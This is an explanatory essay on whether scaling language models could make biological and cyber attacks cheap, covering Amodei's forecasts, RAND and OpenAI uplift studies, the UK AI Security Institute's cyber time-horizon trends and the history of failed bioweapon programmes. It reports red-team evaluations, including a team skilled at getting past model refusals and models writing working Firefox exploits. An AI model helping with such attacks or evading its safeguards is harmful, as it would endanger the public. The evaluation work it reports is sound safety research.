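# Could scaling language models make biological and cyber weapons cheap within years?

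## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

Since 2023, people in the AI industry and in biosecurity research have argued that general-purpose AI systems will let many more people carry out biological and cyber attacks that only skilled specialists could manage before. They usually expect this to happen within a few years. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, presented the best-known version of the argument to the United States Senate in July 2023, in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, and restated it in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

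A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and now also on images and code. It answers questions and can carry out tasks when given tools such as a web browser. Scaling means improving these models by using more computing power and data, either in training or while the model works on a task.

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin that an organism produces, together with some means of spreading it. "Cyber weapon" is a looser term for software, or a series of intrusions, that exploits weaknesses in computer systems to steal, disrupt or destroy. Somebody has to make a biological agent physically, in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological materials), and an infectious one may then spread without further effort. A cyberattack is entirely digital work, which a language model can do without a person doing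 anything physical.

Discussions of AI and biology also often conflate two kinds of software. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences and help to design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models mainly lower barriers by making existing knowledge accessible to more people. Design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they might let an already sophisticated user create something worse than nature has produced. If the two converge, more people could become able to cause that greater harm. Sandbrink described most of this as speculative when he wrote it.

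The design tools are still hard for outsiders to use, though that may change. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and soon getting lost in the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects researchers to put their questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the output in plain language. The claim about cheap weapons is primarily about language models, but combining them with the design tools in this way would extend it to those tools.

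### The argument in steps

Proponents seldom lay the argument out formally. Reduced to its steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Scaling will give language models expert-level skill in the relevant parts of biology and computer security.
2. That skill is what most would-be attackers lack.
3. The price of the skill will fall, and access to it will spread.
4. Defences will not adapt in time.
5. Therefore serious biological and cyber attacks will become cheap within years.

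Some go on to conclude that AI development is a national security matter, which needs premises of its own.

The biological and cyber versions of the claim both assume that scaling will give the same general models both kinds of skill, and that access to those models will spread. They differ in what the attacker lacks. In biology, a model can give advice, but a person still has to carry it out, and some of what that person needs is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words. Sandbrink distinguished three kinds. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and he thought AI assistants might leave this barrier largely in place until laboratory robots improve. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tweaks to a procedure that nobody has written down properly but that somebody could explain. "Communal" tacit knowledge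 comes from combining many fields of expertise. He expected a good AI assistant to make the last two less of an obstacle. Most of this doesn't apply to the cyber version, because an intruder need not learn anything from a model that can run the intrusion itself.

When models become cheaper to run, so does nearly all the labour in a cyberattack, but for a biological weapon only the advice becomes cheaper, while the equipment, materials and months of work cost as much as before.

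Biology and computer security differ even more on defence. Amodei argues that an infectious agent spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly across whole populations. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, compares the costs of attack and defence. It notes that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus at a marginal cost of as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion to develop. In computer security, Amodei sees "at least some hope" that defenders can keep up if they invest.

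The stakes also differ between biological and cyber weapons. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours judges that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to threatening human survival, and that the gravest danger from cyber weapons is that they might give access to other weapons, including biological ones.

The list omits one premise, which is that someone must want to carry out such an attack. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Evidently many people have had the skill but no wish to misuse it. How reassuring that is depends on whether the people who do want to cause harm are the ones a language model would help most. Motive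 is easier to establish for the cyber version of the claim, since theft is profitable and states routinely spy on one another.

### Cheap in what sense, and for whom?

The word "cheap" covers three different things, and an argument that slides between them can seem stronger than it is.

"Cheap" may mean a low cost per attempt, in money and time, or a low cost per success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying spends *c*/*p* on average for each success. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs $10,000 and works one time in a thousand. Each success then costs $10 million on average. A model that tripled the chance of success would lower that to about $3.3 million, even if each attempt still cost $10,000. *c*/*p* suits cyberattacks, which an attacker can launch by the thousand. It suits biological attacks less well, because a small group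 might get only one try before it ran out of money or the police arrived, so *p* matters more than the average over many attempts.

Finally, "cheap" may mean that the attack requires little skill. The $100,000 virus is cheap only in the financial sense. A great many people could raise that sum, but the estimate is for a university laboratory with trained staff. The claim about language models matters because they might remove the need for this expertise.

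How much a model helps also depends on who is attacking. Novices, meaning people with little or no training in the relevant field, stand to gain most from a model that explains things and spots mistakes, but they also start furthest from success. Skilled groups, such as a criminal gang with some programmers or a terrorist cell with a trained microbiologist, may need help only with the one or two steps that defeat them, and a model could also let them attempt something larger. States can already hire specialists, but the drawbacks of biological weapons have often held them back. Sandbrink notes that the United States never put the ones it developed in the 1960s into its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. He thinks design tools could make biological weapons more attractive to states by making them more predictable. The "many more people" part of the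 claim is therefore mostly about novices and small groups, and evidence about states does little to support or undermine it.

### The forecast of 2023

Amodei appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had mentioned similar concerns to senators that March, but Amodei presented a study and a timetable.

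Amodei began with the pace of progress, telling the senators that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the product of three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of between six and twenty times a year. This is growth in what goes into a model, so the claim also needs a link from those inputs to particular dangerous abilities. For that, he relied on the record of earlier models, which had repeatedly gained abilities that had seemed out of reach two years before.

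The biological part rested on six months of work by Anthropic with outside biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that the researchers had studied whether current models could supply it. They found that the models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably", which he called "the first, nascent signs of risk". He extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a substantial risk that models could supply every missing piece, unless developers and governments had put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place by then.

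People often leave out that condition when they repeat the forecast. Amodei left it out himself the same afternoon. In the spoken version, as Hendrix (2023) records it in *Transcript*, he went straight from the missing pieces to "many more actors" carrying out large-scale biological attacks, which he called "a grave threat to US national security". Newspapers then gave only the short end of his range. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that he feared such weapons "in as little as two years". His written forecast was narrower than either of these. It covered only what models would be able to do if nobody restrained them, so neither an absence of attacks nor a model that refuses to help would refute it.

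The evidence behind the forecast was hard for outsiders to assess because they had only Amodei's account of his own company's tests. He understandably described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He said that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting. He said less about cyberattacks, only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible there and in chemistry and nuclear technology.

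Others soon made the biological case in their own terms, among them Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, published in *Nature*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, 73% of respondents had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The surveyors noted that respondents might have chosen those answers because they thought the outcome was likely or only because it would be terrible.

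### The first tests

Researchers want to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does with a model than with other available resources, usually the internet. A model's ability to discuss dangerous biology is weak evidence of uplift. In one early exercise that Sandbrink describes, students without scientific training used language models for an hour and came away with a list of candidate pathogens and ideas about how to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the models had contributed. In January 2024, two organisations published controlled attempts to measure uplift.

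In RAND's planning exercise, Mouton and colleagues formed twelve teams of three researchers and had each play a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan of attack. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, "viability", was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a low score on either side lowered the result more than it would in a simple average. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37, compared with a simple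 average of 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points, and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory range.

Three extra teams, all with access to a model, were more informative than the main comparison. Two of them, with little background in biology or in language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people experienced in getting past a model's refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed that score to the team's diligent reading of the academic literature. Only four experts had marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Still, the spread between teams was many times larger than any difference between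 having a model and lacking one. With only four teams in one group and eight in the other, that spread would have hidden a modest effect.

One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to Google. RAND was therefore testing the models together with their safeguards, the measures a developer uses to limit misuse. Although this fairly tested what a member of the public could have got from the models in 2023, it was a poor test of Amodei's forecast, which was about models without effective restraints.

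*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports a study in which 100 people answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were at student level. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Of those with GPT-4, only the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Graders who did not know which answers came from which group marked them out of ten.

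Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift". Experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask or because they had the unrestricted model, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Participants had a single five-hour session, GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools, and with 100 people the study could detect only very large effects. There was also no agreed standard for how much improvement would be concerning. OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least eight out of ten. On almost every task, more people reached that score with the model than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

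The two studies showed that the models of 2023 gave no dramatic advantage in planning or in looking things up. Amodei had already said as much when he called their help incomplete and unreliable. Many readers went further and took the studies as proof that the fear was overblown. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the studies were too limited to be conclusive, and their design supports him. Both were small enough to miss a real effect. Both also tested only written work, and what novices do at the bench was not tested until a later randomised trial in a wet lab.

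### The restatement of 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in a piece that Fortune (2026) put at 20,000 words. Fortune observed that much of the worry was not new. The central idea is older than language models. Amodei takes it from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals.

The essay also suggests why such attacks have been rare. Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, and seldom wants to kill strangers, while a disturbed loner who may want to lacks the ability. A capable model would break the correlation, because it "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He pictures something like technical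 support, with the model guiding an ordinary person through the process for weeks or months and helping whenever a step fails. This is a stronger claim than that models can supply missing facts, because it implies they could also help with the tacit knowledge that sceptics regard as the real obstacle.

He also answers the sceptics, most of whom he accuses of underrating how fast the technology improves. In 2023 they said that everything was on Google. He replies that this was never true and that by the end of that year models were "clearly" going beyond Google for some steps. The RAND and OpenAI results neither show this nor rule it out, since a model may supply a rare piece of knowledge without making a whole plan measurably better. Sceptics then said that models could not help with the process from end to end. Amodei responds with Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested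 that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas and led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The essay does not give the baseline, so the figure is hard to interpret. Tripling could raise the chance of success from one in ten thousand to three in ten thousand, or from one in five to three in five.

Some opinion at RAND had also shifted. A year after its planning exercise, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

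Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely heard, is that people who could use a model in this way may simply not do so. Biological attacks might infect the attacker, they do not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and months of patient work may be more than a disturbed person can manage. He grants all this but calls it "very flimsy protection", because it would take only one person with the motive. He says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he fears the risk added up over millions of people and several years.

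Amodei gives cyberattacks only one paragraph because they are much less likely to kill than biological attacks and because defenders have better prospects against them. Cyberattacks using AI, which Anthropic only suspected in 2023, had happened by 2026, and he writes that these included large-scale attacks and state-sponsored espionage. He expects AI to become the main way people conduct cyberattacks.

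In the essay, Amodei gave a looser timetable than he had given the Senate. He wrote that "powerful AI", meaning a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, could be one to two years away or considerably further. On biological weapons, he wrote that models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a technical degree outside biology through the whole process. He wrote this in January 2026, halfway through the period he had given the Senate, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and has now ended.

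## Why would larger language models gain these abilities?

Amodei's 2023 forecast started from the growth of computing power. More computing power can lead to skill in hacking or virology through general training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, including textbooks, research papers, computer code and discussions among specialists. A model that predicts such text well has absorbed much of the knowledge in it. Later training rewards the model for completing tasks, especially those whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly. Developers do not have to aim at weapons in either stage. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to break in, and a model that can explain why a harmless experiment failed may be able to do the same for a dangerous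 one.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model, announced in April 2026, to attack software, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They had models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Outsiders cannot check what went into the training, which could still have included plenty of security material among the code. But developers have strong commercial reasons to make models better at programming, so they are likely to keep improving this skill whether or not they want to.

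If general training raises many skills together, newer models should do better in largely unrelated subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. Later models solved more tasks on all six. The gains were largest in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, and much smaller in medicine and on one of the two software benchmarks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, likewise reports improvement in every domain examined, but a doubling every eight months in only some of them. General training evidently improves most skills, but at such different rates that progress in one field is a poor guide to progress in another.

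### More computing power while the model works

Developers can scale inference compute as well as training compute. Inference compute is the computing power used while a model works on a task, and researchers usually measure it in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). With more tokens, a model can plan, run a program, read the error message and try something else. It can also start again from scratch many times.

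Until late 2025, giving models a larger token budget helped little, because many could not stay coherent for long. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, found that newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

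AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in the token budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, going from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

An attacker can buy these gains without a better model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports improvements of up to 59% on simulated multi-step attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical sophistication.

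*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that the gains did not level off within its token budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models of every period. These results conflict less than they seem to, because MIRI also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, and the cyber tests may have stopped before reaching it. In the data of McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that attempted the shorter cyber tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

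MIRI's figures also show that training still matters. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the better-trained one, and the better-trained model scores higher at any given inference budget. Someone with an older model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it longer, but only until longer runs stop improving its results.

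### Measuring cyber skill in hours

AISI measures how fast AI cyber abilities are growing by tracking models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the method and results.

The tasks are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained security exercises where the solver has to find and exploit a planted weakness. AISI measured each task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran the models on the tasks and calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It knew this was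 low but kept the cap so that it could compare models from different dates.

Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on tasks of this type that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. The model will also solve some much longer tasks, though less reliably.

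AISI next fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of frontier models, the most capable general models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

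### A worked extrapolation

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Suppose that somebody in the autumn of 2025 had wanted to know when models would reach a horizon of that length. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, the time it needs to reach *H* is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀).

Twelve hours is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, so the horizon has to double about five and a half times (log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5). If each doubling takes 8 months, this takes 44 months, until about May 2029. If each takes 4.7 months, it takes 26 months, until about November 2027.

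By spring 2026, about seven months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the cap.

AISI estimates the horizon from results on all the tasks, so failures on shorter ones can lower it even when a model finishes the six longest. Finishing those six therefore doesn't show that models have a 12-hour horizon, or that they made 26 months of predicted progress in seven months, which would mean a doubling every five or six weeks. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI analysis, put the horizon of frontier models at roughly 2 hours with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens.

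Going from 16 minutes to 2 hours takes 2.9 doublings, which would have taken almost 14 months on the February trend. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the later analysis's doubling time for models of the past year as 67 to 91 days, at which 2.9 doublings take between six and nine months. On this more careful reading, the February estimate was too slow by a factor of about two, rather than the factor of nearly four implied by the naive comparison with Mythos Preview.

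The token budget affects a model's measured time horizon as much as its release date does. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of frontier models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend also became about 60% steeper, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days according to The Decoder, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

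*Think Fast* (2026) supports the idea that much of the recent rapid progress comes from models making better use of working time. It estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons also grew exponentially, but they took 246 to 387 days to double, depending on the subject. The comparison with AISI's results is loose because the tasks differ and the figures for single subjects are noisy. Still, models seem to be improving much more slowly at answering without written reasoning than at tasks they have time to work on.

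### Should anyone trust the curve?

AISI's evidence is weakest on the longest tasks, which matter most for the forecast. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. If they were a random sample of all such tasks, a model that could do 80% of such tasks would pass all six about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A model could therefore pass all six and still fail many similar tasks. The suite also ends at 12 hours, so AISI cannot measure how quickly the best models' reliability declines on longer tasks.

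AISI also has only a few human timings for those six tasks. If an expert would need 6 hours for a task that AISI counts as 12, the estimate is off by one doubling, or 4.7 months on the February trend. An error that affected every task by the same factor would shift all the horizons without changing the doubling time, but errors confined to the long tasks would distort the trend for the newest models.

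The fit is based on few models, but when AISI left out any one of them, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also fitted its own curve to results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons on software tasks, and got 4.2 months. This is useful support because METR uses different tasks and human timings. But both organisations test many of the same companies' models, so a slowdown at those companies would show up in both series.

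A longer time horizon in these tests shows that a model can do more work without help, but not how likely it is to succeed in attacking a particular company. Capture-the-flag tasks cover only some of the skills that an intruder needs. Even AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks with many steps, lacked active defenders when AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

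The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that cautious forecasts have done badly. AISI's November and February estimates were both too slow. It later predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest range, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the OpenAI model did so in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that a set-up error had given the model more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying in December 2026 that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow.

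The exponential growth AISI found in the length of tasks models can complete may not continue. AISI itself calls the trend neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and it might plausibly slow because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. Token use follows a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. If this relationship holds, task length can keep doubling at a constant cost per attempt only if tokens get cheaper, or models need fewer of them for the same task, at nearly the same rate. Progress is also less smooth than the curve suggests. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

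For cyber weapons, much of this uncertainty is about how far models will improve beyond their current level. Existing models can already complete exercises that take an expert a full working day, and only a long reversal, not slower progress, would undo that. The claim about biological weapons depends far more on extrapolation.

### Does biology follow the same path?

Larger models will probably get better at part of the work in biology, because reading papers, combining findings from several fields, planning an experiment and suggesting why it went wrong can all be done in text. The training data contains many examples, specialists can grade the answers, and the general gains in reasoning that help with code should help here too. It is reasonable to expect these skills to keep improving as long as models in general do, but AISI's doubling times come from cyber tasks and do not measure the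 rate of improvement in biology.

In computer security, a model can run its own program and see within seconds whether it works, but biology mostly lacks such fast feedback. AISI found that extra inference compute helps most where models can check their work in this way, and suggests that gains "may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed, or noisy".

The tests by McFadyen and colleagues support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, letting models submit further answers raised their success by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they did not. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 of a point, and models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. HealthBench is very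 different from laboratory work, and the models had no tools, so other set-ups might do better. But the result shows that a model may gain little from thinking longer when it cannot test its conclusions.

Laboratory work gives feedback slowly. A single computer can run a one-minute test of a program more than 500,000 times a year, while a week-long experiment can be run only 52 times unless somebody pays for more benches and people. The results are also harder to interpret, since an experiment may fail because the plan was wrong, a sample was contaminated or the experimenter's hand slipped. Models also have less to learn from, since adding more text adds little tacit knowledge. Laboratory robots that record every step could eventually supply both the feedback and the data.

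However skilled they become, larger models do not supply materials, equipment, physical labor or access. A biological attacker still has to find all four. A cyberattacker's main obstacle is access, both to the target's network (in AISI's early ranges, the model started with a foothold inside) and to a capable model that will assist with the attack.

A simple calculation illustrates how this limits the effect of scaling in biology. Let *a* be the chance that a would-be attacker's plan and advice are good enough, and *b* the chance that an attacker with a good enough plan and advice can carry them out. The chance of success is *p* = *a* × *b*. If, for illustration, *a* is 30% and *b* is 1%, then *p* is 0.3%. A model that raises *a* to 90% triples *p* to 0.9%. Even flawless advice would raise *p* only to 1%, because *p* cannot exceed *b*.

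The dispute between Amodei and the sceptics is largely about whether *b* will rise. If a model can only provide a plan, *b* hardly changes, and further scaling soon stops mattering. If it can coach a person through the work, as Amodei expects, *b* rises and the ceiling rises with it. Coaching can improve technique and catch mistakes, but it cannot supply missing materials or access to a laboratory. How much it could raise *b* therefore depends on whether people who try usually fail for lack of skill or for lack of materials and access.

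## What makes biological weapons hard to build?

Very few people outside governments have tried to build a biological weapon, so the evidence on why attempts fail comes from a handful of cases. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* lists the letters and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme as the only known attempts by non-state actors to make a biological agent and spread it through the air.

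A biological attack has five broad stages. Someone has to want to attack (intent), work out how (planning), obtain an agent and the equipment to handle it (acquisition), grow enough of it and keep it harmful until the attack (production), and get it to the victims (delivery). The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point", and adds that AI's usefulness at each stage depends on what its users can already do.

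### What happened to those who tried

Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, estimates that the group had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain a bacterial toxin. The liquid didn't sicken mice exposed to it, or a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1990 the cult sprayed it from trucks anyway, near Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it tried anthrax bacteria, apparently without harming anyone.

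Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never had a strain that could cause harm. Secrecy and lack of skill contributed to this apparent shortage of materials. Members had avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace them, and the head of the programme, who had studied viruses, lacked practical experience with bacteria. Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, because even with a better strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and its methods of spreading it were so crude that few outsiders would have fallen ill. He blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a better-run group might get further.

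Aum did kill people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CTC Sentinel gives 13 deaths and Transformer gives 14. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the gas. Transformer estimates that the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds or even thousands, and suggests that current models, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, might have helped plan the release.

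The anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. A 2008 official statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *AP*, describes him as a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official summary, which traced the material to a single batch that Ivins had made and looked after. He died in July 2008, before any trial, so no court tested the department's conclusion. If that conclusion is correct, one person with years of practice and a government laboratory can carry out a small attack alone, and would have little need of a language model.

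The Soviet Union had far greater resources than either. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the Soviet programme. Yet Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, found that the programme often struggled to repeat its own work. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia but took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

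She gives more examples in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at another Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists, who started with no such teachers, told her they needed about two decades. She thinks only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded, and to a rather limited extent.

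The two states had the materials, the buildings and the money, so their delays are good evidence that skill is a separate barrier. The delays are weaker evidence about terrorists, because a military programme aims to produce large quantities of a dependable weapon, and a group content with a small or unreliable attack might need much less time.

### The tacit knowledge thesis

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the difficulty to tacit knowledge that written instructions leave out, including skills that people are not aware of using. Some of this knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Expertise with one agent also transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches agents after failing may have to start learning again.

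Secrecy makes all this harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that covert programmes restrict the flow of knowledge among their own staff. Such programmes also lose time to scares. When police arrested three of Aum's leaders in 1990 over a land purchase, the cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its biological facilities. Broken equipment is also harder to fix, because a secret laboratory cannot safely call a repair technician.

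Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence analysts assess these weapons, reached a similar view in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*. In Patel's account of a 2013 talk, Vogel said analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley saw the same habit in people who had built the weapons. She asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind.

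The tacit knowledge thesis explains past failures better than it predicts future ones. Vogel's article *Bioweapons proliferation* warns that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are inadequate for assessing a threat. Nobody can reliably predict how much of a task a person must learn by doing. A knowledge gap that stopped a Soviet plant in the 1980s may also have closed since then, because equipment has improved and scientists have published more. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information technology had already made some tacit knowledge less of a barrier.

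### Can the skill be put into words?

In a RAND paper published in its final form in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey go much further and reject the assumption that building a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, summarises their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge for a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, so anything someone puts into words is no longer tacit. They then break laboratory skill into separate capabilities and ask whether a model can give guidance on each.

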